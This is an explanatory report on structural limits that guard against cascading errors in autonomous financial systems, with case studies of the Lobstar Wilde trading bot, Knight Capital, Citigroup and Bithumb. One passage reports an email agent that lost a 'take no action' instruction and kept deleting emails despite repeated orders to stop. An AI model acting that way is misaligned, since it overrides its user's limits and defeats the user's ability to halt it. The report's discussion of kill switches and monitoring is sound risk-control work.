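# Structural limits against cascading errors in autonomous financial systems

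## What is a structural limit, and what does it protect against?

A structural limit is a constraint on software that people set in advance and the surrounding system enforces, whatever the software decides. The simplest example is a cap on the size of a single payment. Financial firms place such limits on programs that trade, pay or change customer balances without a person approving each action. Fixed trading algorithms have worked under these limits for years, and the question now is what limits to place on AI agents that hold their own money.

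An accident in February 2026 shows how a limit differs from an instruction. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, and told it to make no mistakes. On 22 February, within three days of going live, the bot was about to tip a stranger on the social network X but sent its entire holding of one token instead. The holding was worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account, Boston 25 News reported.

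Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traced the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Strangers had created a token in the bot's name and put five percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens, into its wallet. When someone asked for money, the bot's routine was to buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and send them the purchase. Then a malformed message made the bot's session impossible to load, and Pash had to start a new one. The notes on disk survived, but the wallet balance had appeared only in the lost conversation. The bot recovered the routine from old transcripts, but not the balance. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (about $320) to treat an uncle's tetanus, the bot bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its balance after the purchase instead of before. It found 52 million tokens, mistook them all for the purchase and sent them.

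Accounts differ on the cause of the error and the size of the loss. The incident record in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misread request. In Pash's more detailed account, the bot read the request correctly but got a quantity wrong, so clearer wording from the stranger would not have prevented the error. Pash puts the loss at $450,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts it at $441,000 and reports that the recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. A thinly traded token has no firm price, so the case is better evidence of how such an error happens than of how much it costs.

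An instruction to "make no mistakes" could not have helped, because nothing in the bot's working record marked the payment as a mistake at the time of the transfer. The amount matched what the bot had calculated it had just bought. An instruction works only through the software's own interpretation of the situation, which was wrong in this case.

An agent can also lose an instruction. Willison's weblog reproduced the case of Summer Yue, who had told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. Her inbox was so large that the agent's software compressed its working memory, which removed the instruction. The agent kept deleting emails despite repeated messages telling it to stop.

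If the wallet software had instead refused any outgoing transfer above $500, the tips and the $500 task payments that Pash describes would all have gone through. The bot would still have had the wrong number, but the transfer of 22 February would have failed. The Finder guide that Boston 25 News carried recommends spending limits, manual approval and frequent checks of the activity feed. It adds that none of these would have stopped Lobstar Wilde, which was not a customer of the platforms in question and erred too fast for anyone to react. That is fair about the activity feed but wrong about a spending limit, which does not need anyone to react.

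### Which systems are in question

In this report, an *autonomous financial system* is software that trades, pays or changes balances without a person approving each action. It need not be intelligent. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, uses the test of whether a system can start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. A simple script that controls a wallet can therefore qualify, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot does not if it cannot create an obligation.

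Trading algorithms are the oldest kind of autonomous financial system. EU law, as quoted in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders. The definition excludes programs that only route orders to an exchange.

Automated payouts attract less attention, perhaps because they look like customer service. But a program that grants refunds or service credits, or raises a customer's credit limit, commits a firm's money just as a trading program does. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) treats all of these as actions with a measurable size that needs a ceiling.

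Autonomous financial systems also include AI agents with a wallet or a brokerage account. Lobstar Wilde was a private experiment, but Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026. According to the Finder guide, all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

### How one error grows

Most businesses can absorb one wrong payment of ordinary size. Large losses come when something multiplies the error, commonly by repeating it, enlarging it or passing it to other systems.

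A program stuck in a loop can turn a small error into a large loss. If a refund program fails to record a $200 refund as paid and tries again every second, it will pay out $720,000 in an hour, even though each refund looks normal. To limit such repetition in trading, Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to count how many times an algorithmic strategy has run and to disable the trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions.

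A wrong unit or quantity enlarges an error in a single step. If one program writes an amount in cents and the next reads it as dollars, the payment grows a hundredfold. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was a larger error of this type. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, put the transfer at 1,000 times the intended number of tokens.

Errors also spread, because most financial software takes its inputs from other software and has no independent way to check them. In 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading schemes built on large language models, says the episode erased $136 billion in minutes because automated systems acted on a single unverified headline. The same thing can happen on a small scale inside one firm. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a chain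 of fraud checks in which the identity check, the device check and the scoring model each work as specified, but the chain still turns away a legitimate customer. In Lobstar Wilde's case the wallet reported its balance correctly, but the next step treated that balance as the size of a purchase.

Speed makes all of these errors worse. When a program repeats a payment in a loop, the loss is the size of each payment times the number sent before somebody intervenes, so a program that acts a hundred times faster does a hundred times the damage in the same reaction time. A misplaced unit may leave no time to react, since the first action causes the whole loss. An incorrect figure that has spread can trigger further trades or payments before anyone corrects the original. The software can also be too slow to limit the damage itself. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measured one language-model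 trading system, TradingAgents, at more than four minutes per decision, which is far too slow to respond to a fast fall in prices.

Errors also do more harm when payments are final. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares an agent with a conventional credit model. A person usually has time to review the model's estimate and some chance of reversing the decision before it causes a loss. An agent's output, however, is already an action. If that action is a blockchain transfer, no bank can reverse it. Each payment made by a faulty loop is then a permanent loss, and an oversized transfer is recovered only if the recipient chooses to return the money. If an error has spread, correcting the source does not recover what later systems have already paid.

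### The kinds of limit

*Blast radius* is the usual name for the most that one faulty action or setting can affect before something stops it. Structural limits reduce the blast radius in different ways, and ordinary products already include several of them.

A *per-action cap* is the largest value allowed for one order, payment or transfer without further approval. Coinbase lets customers cap the size of an agent's trades, and the European regulation requires maximum order values and volumes. The cap guards against the misplaced-unit error but does not stop the refund loop, because each $200 refund is below the cap.

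A *rolling cap* covers that gap by limiting the total within any period of a set length, such as any 24 hours. With a rolling cap of $10,000 a day, the refund program would have stopped after 50 refunds, less than a minute into its loop. Aldridge and Krawciw argue for using both caps together because many small actions can add up to a loss that no single action would cause.

The *balance ceiling* is the money or position available to the system. It limits what the system can lose, provided that the system cannot borrow or refill the account. Robinhood's agents trade from a dedicated, separately funded account, but Webull's disclosures describe a direct connection to the customer's main brokerage account and mention no separate sub-account. Pash seems to have had a balance ceiling in mind when he put only $50,000 in the wallet. It failed because strangers could add to the balance, and by the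 time of the accident the wallet held several times that amount. A balance ceiling works only if somebody controls deposits as well as withdrawals.

A *permission* defines which kinds of action a system may take, which counterparties it may deal with, and which assets it may handle. If an agent may buy and sell on an exchange but may not send assets to outside addresses, it can still make a poor trade, but it cannot give its holdings away.

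A *consistency constraint* requires two quantities to agree. For example, a payout may not exceed the assets held, or a refund may not exceed the original charge. The right rule for Lobstar Wilde would have been that a gift may not contain more tokens than the purchase that funded it. Such a rule works without anyone having to decide what counts as a large payment, so it can catch errors that a high cap would let through.

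### Hard and soft limits

Each of these limits can be hard or soft. The person or program taking an action cannot override a *hard limit* but can dismiss the warning produced by a *soft limit*. On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority published guidance for supervisors of algorithmic trading, intended to make national supervision more consistent (ESMA, 2026). The law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, describes hard blocks on orders as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended.

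The recommendation makes sense for human traders, who will often notice an extra zero when a warning appears. With an autonomous system, the warning may go back to the same software that made the error. If Lobstar Wilde had been asked to confirm its transfer of 52 million tokens, it would have checked the amount against the same wrong figure. A soft limit that only the software sees is little more than another instruction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore recommends writing loss limits into code outside the language model, where the model's output cannot override them.

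A hard limit can escalate an action instead of refusing it. Under *escalation*, the system holds the action and sends it to a named person or body with the authority to decide. Aldridge and Krawciw prefer this to automatic denial for payments above an agent's ceiling, since a customer with a valid claim to a large refund should still get it. They also insist that the ceiling apply regardless of the agent's confidence, because an agent can be highly confident and wrong. Whether a limit is hard depends on its *enforcement point*, the place in an action's path where the limit is checked and the action can be stopped. A limit written only in the agent's instructions has no enforcement point outside the agent.

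### Prevention, detection and repair

Structural limits are a form of prevention because they act before money moves. Detection means noticing trouble once it has begun, and repair means reversing or compensating for the damage. The preamble to the European Commission regulation separates the three on the ground that different risks need different controls. It calls for controls before an order goes out, real-time alerts during trading, and further controls afterwards.

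Two well-known safeguards act only after something has gone wrong. A *kill switch* stops a system once someone or something has detected trouble. A *circuit breaker* has a threshold fixed in advance, like a cap, but it pauses trading in an instrument or a whole market only after prices have moved by that amount. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents from different organisations, classifies monitoring with tiered circuit breakers as recovery, and a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade as prevention.

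### What a limit can and cannot change

A structural limit bounds how much each error can cost. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve staff writing in their own names, adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses and express the expected harm from an agent as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and its blast radius. A cap leaves the probability unchanged. A program that makes 10,000 payments a month and gets one in a thousand wrong makes ten errors a month with or without a cap. Without a cap, a single error can empty the account. With a hard cap of $500 per payment, all ten errors can cost at most $5,000 in total.

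Multiplying the averages of the formula's factors would understate the danger, because the factors tend to rise together. Nagaraj and Lee note that permissions an agent rarely uses may become active under stress, just when a harmful action is more likely. They also say that limits on blast radius do not help against harm that is both irreversible and shared by many agents running on one model. For such harm they favor more drastic prevention, such as removing the agent's ability to take the dangerous action.

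## What happened when a limit was missing or incomplete?

The fullest account of Lobstar Wilde's error comes from the man who built the bot. Regulators have examined errors inside large financial firms much more closely. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when its software kept trading after filling its customers' orders. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created orders for $444 billion. In February 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin, about fourteen times as many as it held.

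Each of these cases began with a person's mistake, which conventional software, not an AI agent, carried out on a scale that no person could have matched. The cases are a fair guide to how limits work, since a cap blocks an oversized order whatever software sends it, but they are little evidence of how often AI agents will make mistakes. They are also a biased sample, because nobody publishes a report on an order that a limit blocked.

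### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of this trading passed through an automated router called SMARS, which received a "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was complete. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what went wrong. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

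In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a safeguard counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which disabled it for Power Peg. Knight didn't test Power Peg after the move, so it didn't discover that the function would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

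In 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part in the New York Stock Exchange's upcoming program for retail investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determined which function the router ran. A "yes" would run the new function on a server with the new code, but would run Power Peg on a server with the old code.

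Knight began copying the new code to the eight SMARS servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and no one noticed. When the exchange's program opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept rapidly sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

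In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of 74 other stocks that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

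Knight's customer interface and order management system both checked for erroneous orders before anything reached SMARS, its order router. Those checks could not catch the error because the 212 orders were correct when they arrived. The error arose inside the router, after the last adequate check. According to the SEC, Knight lacked sufficient controls on SMARS's output, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

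SMARS did have a price limit, which kept each order within 9.5 percent of the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. But the limit did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, such as the 212 orders. A price limit also would not have restricted the number of trades. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped much either, since the average trade was for only about 100 shares. The failure was like the refund loop in the previous section, but on a much larger scale.

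Knight also had a $2 million position limit on its 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The unwanted trades went into this account, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so nothing happened when the account exceeded it. If the final positions of $6.65 billion had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, and a limit that could block orders would have halted the router within about a second.

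Knight also had no firm-wide exposure cap that could automatically block new orders. It relied on staff to watch PMON, a monitoring tool that showed positions only after trades had executed. PMON generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember each limit to recognize a breach. In heavy trading, its figures ran late. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account at the open, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

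Knight had an earlier chance to catch the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the trading began, Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff did not have the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

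According to the SEC, a second check of the installation, monitoring that included the emails, or a new test of Power Peg in 2005 could have averted the accident or exposed the fault. All of these depend on someone finding this particular fault before it does harm. Comparing shares sent with shares ordered is more robust because it would have stopped a router whether the two numbers differed because of a missing counter, a duplicated message or a fault nobody had thought of.

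Knight had tended to fix only the most recent problem. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted live prices from it, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. According to the settlement announcement (SEC, 2013), when Knight reviewed its controls, it largely listed the ones it already had and confirmed that they worked. Reviewing only existing controls could not show Knight which limits were missing.

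The settlement cost Knight a further $12 million. It was the first penalty under the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. By then Knight's parent company had merged with another firm, GETCO.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, hard limits at Citigroup's London desk blocked more than half of a very large order before it reached the market. The rest went through because the limits applied to each stock separately, not to the order's total.

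On a UK bank holiday, a client asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. To hedge part of the resulting exposure, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single instruction that covers many stocks. The desk's spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the desk's order system. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the form had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

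The trader did check the total, but a second fault hid the error. The field the trader checked multiplies the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down that morning, so PTE used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. As with Lobstar Wilde, the check failed because the wrong number happened to match the expected one.

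At 08:56, PTE displayed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft blocks. The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all." The trader chose the override without reading the list, dismissing every soft block with one click.

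The most relevant of those soft blocks was a $100 million limit on a basket's total value, the quantity that was wrong. The trader had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see its warning. Because the price data was missing, the warning showed only that the total "cannot be found" instead of the $444 billion figure. The same missing data had also undermined the trader's own check.

The hard blocks worked as designed. They stopped any order for a single stock that was worth more than $2 billion or covered more than 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. But PTE cancelled only those orders and let the other 291 continue, even though so many breaches at once were strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last pop-up, which correctly showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the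 trader had intended.

The $2 billion cap was loose compared with the orders it was meant to control. The intended basket was split across 349 stocks and averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the cap was about 12,000 times the average order. The erroneous basket averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, still below the cap. Because the cap applied to each stock separately, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion without breaching it.

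The orders then moved to CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system. It did not accept seven of them, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and holiday market closures. The FCA counts these in the $255 billion it reports as blocked, although their size was not the reason. The remaining 284 orders went to an algorithm that splits a large order into small pieces and sells them over the day, in line with the usual pattern of trading.

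| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Left free to continue | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

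The figures are the FCA's, and the last steps do not add up exactly. Because the algorithm sold slowly, less than one percent of the $189 billion had sold by the time the trader cancelled. Citigroup had chosen that pace to get a good price rather than to guard against typing errors. If the trader had sent the basket for immediate execution, the later controls would have had far less time to act.

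Four automatic controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 orders while they were being carried out. One control paused the selling of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had first set the threshold at 5 percent, raised it to 15 percent in March 2020 when the pandemic made prices volatile, and never reviewed it afterwards. At 15 percent, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that a 5 percent threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

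The bank also relied on staff to monitor orders. The team that monitored the bank's own orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went in, to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and escalated none of them. When share prices fell, its staff called other desks and searched the newswires for the cause. A separate risk team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed about the remaining eight at 09:31, twenty minutes after the selling had stopped.

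The trader noticed the problem while checking something else. At 09:07 the bank's risk system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing rapidly, instead of the positive exposure of about $1.1 billion expected from the client's trade. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after it had started to execute.

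By then an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4 percent. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The two UK regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. In the same month BaFin, the German regulator, fined the group's German arm almost €13 million for lacking effective limits and controls against erroneous orders in its algorithmic trading.

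Both UK regulators identify the same missing limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, with a threshold of $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never extended it to Europe. Citigroup also had a hard block that rejected any order larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume, but applied it only to orders that bypassed the CitiSmart algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped every order. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had installed both blocks on the London desk, cut the cap on single-stock orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5 percent, so technical difficulty does not seem to be why these limits had been missing.

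The bank had also received warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticized its controls every year from 2018 and wrote to trading firms in August 2020 about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. That same month, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers in its European share-trading business did not monitor whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately. A November 2020 audit of the desk's business line judged only 61 percent of the tested controls effective. That month, a trader on the desk closed a pop-up that correctly described a problem with an order, and later explained that traders saw that pop-up often. The regulator acknowledges that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the issues its own reviewers had raised, but the pop-up that let a trader dismiss all its alerts at once was still in use in May 2022.

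An incident at Citigroup in 2021 closely resembled Knight's. In January the bank switched off a check in its order router because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's control against duplicate orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed the problem, but the router had generated more than a million orders by the time staff cancelled the parent order. No alert had gone off inside the bank because the bug had disabled the control that would have raised one.

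### Bithumb, 6 February 2026

Bithumb's mistaken payout was worth less than a tenth of Citigroup's basket, but the exchange had no automatic limit to block it. The public record is less detailed than for Knight and Citigroup. It consists of press reports and short official statements, and no regulator has published a full reconstruction.

Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, was paying out prizes from a promotional event when an employee entered the amounts in bitcoin instead of won. The payouts went through at around 19:00, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026). The exchange had meant to give away 620,000 won, or about $420, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026). Instead, 249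 customers received a total of 620,000 bitcoin, then worth about $41 billion. One bitcoin cost roughly 98 million won, so the error multiplied the value of the payout by about 98 million.

The intended reward per customer remains unclear. The Korea Herald gives it as 2,000 won, as does Dong-Ilbo's *금감원장 “빗썸 오지급 코인 팔았으면 재앙…원물 반환이 원칙* (2026), which attributes the figure to Bithumb's announcement. But 249 rewards of 2,000 won come to only 498,000 won. The 620,000 won total implies an average of about 2,490 won, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that one winner received 50,000 bitcoin. Prizes of different sizes, most of them around 2,000 won, would fit all of these figures.

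An exchange can credit coins it does not have because a customer's balance is only an entry in its database. Trades between customers change only these entries, and coins move on the blockchain only when a customer withdraws them. *Bithumb's Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges* (Jin, 2026) reports that Bithumb held 42,619 bitcoin for its customers and 175 of its own at the end of September 2025. The software did not compare the payout with either number.

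About 80 of the recipients sold coins, Dong-A Ilbo reported. Their sales totaled 1,788 bitcoin that did not exist, and bitcoin's price on Bithumb fell by as much as 17 percent. The exchange noticed the error at 19:20 and suspended trading and withdrawals about 15 minutes later, after the nonexistent coins had been in circulation for roughly 35 minutes.

Bithumb then cancelled the entries for the unsold coins, which were 99.7 percent of the total. It also recovered 93 percent of the coins that recipients had sold, leaving about 125 outstanding, worth around 13 billion won ($9 million). According to The Korea Herald, recipients had moved about 3 billion won of the proceeds to personal accounts and spent roughly 10 billion won on other assets. Bithumb promised customers who had sold at the depressed price the full difference plus ten percent, and promised 20,000 won to everyone who was logged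 in at the time. The compensation came to about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million), according to official data reported in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026).

Bithumb's payout was worth about 29 times Citigroup's actual sales, but Bithumb lost only a small fraction of what Knight or even Citigroup lost. Luck and the design of the ledger explain most of the difference. Almost all of the phantom coins were still in Bithumb's own database, where the exchange could delete them. Withdrawals would have been far harder to reverse. In the worst case, recipients could have emptied the exchange of about 43,000 real bitcoin, nearly all of which belonged to other customers. Those coins were worth about 4.2 trillion won, more than four times Bithumb's equity of 930 billion won.

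Korea JoongAng Daily compares this mistake to an almost identical one at Samsung Securities, a Korean brokerage, in 2018. An employee distributing dividends to staff entered shares instead of cash. The system created more shares than the company was authorized to issue, some of the phantom shares were traded, and the share price fell sharply.

Upbit, the largest Korean exchange, says it has had a safeguard against this kind of error since 2017. It told The Korea Herald that its systems block any distribution of coins it does not hold, and that it pays event rewards from a separate account funded in advance. The first limit would have stopped Bithumb's payout, because the 620,000 bitcoin exceeded the 43,000 that Bithumb held. It would not have stopped the same mistake in a smaller promotion. Twenty winners at 2,000 bitcoin each would have received 40,000, which Bithumb could have covered with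 its customers' coins. A separate reward account would block a payout in the wrong unit even with so few winners, if it contained only the prize money.

Korea's regulators sent inspectors to the five main exchanges from 10 February to 6 March. They found that every exchange held at least as much cryptocurrency as its books showed, according to MLex's *South Korea tightens crypto-exchange controls after Bithumb mistaken payout* (2026). They also found weaknesses in the exchanges' controls, which 채 (2026) details in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*. Three exchanges compared their books with their actual coins only once a day. Four let a single employee or department head approve a payout, and four did not automatically check payouts against what was planned. Two did not keep the accounts for high-risk manual payments separate from the company's own. The findings do not name the exchanges,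 so they cannot be used to check what Upbit says about itself.

The standard that the exchanges had agreed on for their computer systems in July 2025 was of little help because it did not cover promotional giveaways. A representative of the industry body told Dong-A Ilbo that Bithumb's accident was too unusual for self-regulation to control easily. Limits written around the products that seem important can miss risks elsewhere, because even a $420 giveaway that looked like marketing used the same ledger as everything else on the exchange.

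On 6 April the exchanges adopted a joint resolution on stronger controls at a meeting described in the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The regulators planned to make every exchange, by the end of May, compare its books with the coins it holds every five minutes and halt trading automatically if the two differed widely. As 채 points out, this limits how long an error can last but does not prevent it. Other planned rules act earlier by requiring exchanges to keep separate accounts for high-risk payouts, obtain more than one approval, and automatically reject any payout whose unit or total differs from the plan. The regulators also intend to write the measures into a forthcoming law on digital assets.

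Penalties for the payout itself came more slowly. The Financial Supervisory Service, which carries out inspections, found problems throughout Bithumb's internal controls and planned to begin sanctions proceedings after a legal review. The 36.8 billion won fine and six-month partial suspension that Bithumb received in March 2026 were for breaches of anti-money-laundering rules that inspectors had found the year before, according to Dong-Ilbo's *빗썸 특금법 위반으로 과태료 368억원, 일부 영업정지 6개월 중징계* (2026).

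The head of the Financial Supervisory Service said in February that customers who sold the bitcoin must return the bitcoin itself, even if buying it back costs more than they received. His agency then clarified that he was stating a legal principle and that it had no power to order anyone to return coins, Dong-A Ilbo reported. If a recipient refuses, Bithumb's remaining option is to sue.

### The constraint that would have acted first

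The last column of the table below lists the structural limit that would have stopped each error earliest. For Citigroup, the regulators say this themselves. For Knight, the SEC lists the comparison as a missing control, but the claim that it would have acted first is an inference from the sequence of events. The Bithumb entry is also an inference, based on a rule that Korean regulators proposed afterwards and on the assumption that the plan itself was correct.

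| Case | Error | What the existing limits did | Time to stop | Cost | Constraint that would have acted earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers kept sending orders | Checks came before the faulty router; a $2 million account limit could not block orders | About 45 minutes | Loss above $460 million; $12 million penalty | Shares sent may not exceed shares ordered, checked as orders leave the router (inference) |
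| Citigroup, 2022 | Value typed into the quantity field | Hard blocks on single stocks stopped $248 billion; soft blocks stopped nothing | About 14 minutes | Loss of $48 million; UK fines of £61.6 million | Hard block on the total value of a basket (stated by both UK regulators) |
| Bithumb, 2026 | Bitcoin entered in place of won | No automatic limit compared the payout with the plan or with holdings | About 35 minutes | About $1.6 million in compensation; about 125 bitcoin outstanding after the initial recovery | A payout must match the unit and total of its approved plan (inference) |

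## Why not detect the error and undo it?

A structural limit has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. A hard cap blocks or delays legitimate large payments along with mistaken ones, and somebody has to think of the limit before the error happens. The alternative is to let the system run, monitor it closely, stop it when something looks wrong, and then reverse the damage or pay for it.

### The case for repair

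Monitoring does not interfere with useful work. If a firm's agent sends thousands of small payments a month and one legitimate payment of $80,000, a $500 cap holds up the large payment every month, whereas a monitor lets it through and examines it afterwards.

Monitoring can also catch errors that nobody foresaw, including errors that stay inside every limit. Aldridge and Krawciw demonstrate this with a simulated trading program that adjusts the size of its positions to trading costs, under a fixed position limit. Partway through the run, they made the program react six times as strongly to costs, to imitate a learned behavior that no one had approved. Every position stayed within the limit, so the limit could not have caught the change, and the change need not have hurt profits. A monitor that compared the program's decisions with its costs raised an alarm 55 periods after the change. A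 version that could also rerun the program on hypothetical costs raised one after 7. Neither raised a false alarm in the 100 periods set aside to check for them. Because the data were synthetic, the test shows that such detection is possible, but not how well it would work on a real trading desk.

Repair can also be very effective. Bithumb, for example, cancelled almost all of its mistaken credits. If a firm cannot recover the money, insurance or the firm's own funds can still compensate the customer.

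### The loss before a stop

For a faulty program that loses money at a steady rate:

*loss before a stop = rate of loss × delay*

The delay between the first bad action and the last includes the time to notice the problem, find the source, decide to stop, and make the stop take effect. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute over about 45 minutes, so at that rate even a five-minute response would have cost about $50 million.

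The same arithmetic applies to the two monitors in Aldridge and Krawciw's test. If the altered program had lost $10,000 per period, the loss would have reached $70,000 before the faster alarm and $550,000 before the slower one. Their alarm also triggers a review instead of stopping the program, and the review adds to the delay.

Faster detection does little when one action causes the whole loss, as Lobstar Wilde's transfer did. It can also do little against a rapid series of actions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI agents, describes an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

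One remedy is a compulsory delay before each action takes effect, as in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the delay is longer than the time needed to detect and cancel a mistake, the mistake causes no loss. But the delay also holds up every correct action. A supplier can usually wait a few hours for a payment, but a program that quotes prices to a market cannot wait that long to change them.

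### Kill switches and confidence

A person who sees a problem can trigger a kill switch, as can a measurement such as the day's losses or the number of orders. With an AI model, low confidence in its own decision can also be the trigger. This is attractive because it adapts to each case, letting a large payment through when the model's confidence is high and stopping a small one when it is low.

Aldridge and Krawciw warn against using a model's stated confidence in its output. Citing work by Chen and colleagues, they argue that the generation process biases the stated figure, and that signals from inside the model are a better guide to accuracy. In fraud control, a criminal can also submit many slightly different transactions, see which ones the model approves, and learn how to get a reassuring score.

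The proposed kill switch therefore uses a signal that outsiders never see. The signal could be how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, or how far a transaction lies from those on which the firm validated the model. The firm measures the model's confidence this way during a period when it knows the model worked properly, and sets a threshold some distance below the average. When confidence falls below the threshold, the system holds the transaction for a person to review, because automatically refusing it would harm honest customers and automatically approving it would defeat the purpose of the switch.

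Even a good confidence signal cannot replace a limit on action size, because a model can be confident and wrong. Confidence reflects how well a case fits what the model has learned and the information available to it. If that information is wrong but looks ordinary, confidence may stay high. Nobody measured the Lobstar Wilde bot's confidence in its transfer, but there was no obvious reason for it to be low.

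Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge that if a fault is already present when the firm calibrates the kill switch's threshold, the switch will treat the fault as normal. They also note that an outside supplier's update to part of the system can make the confidence signal less reliable without setting off an alarm.

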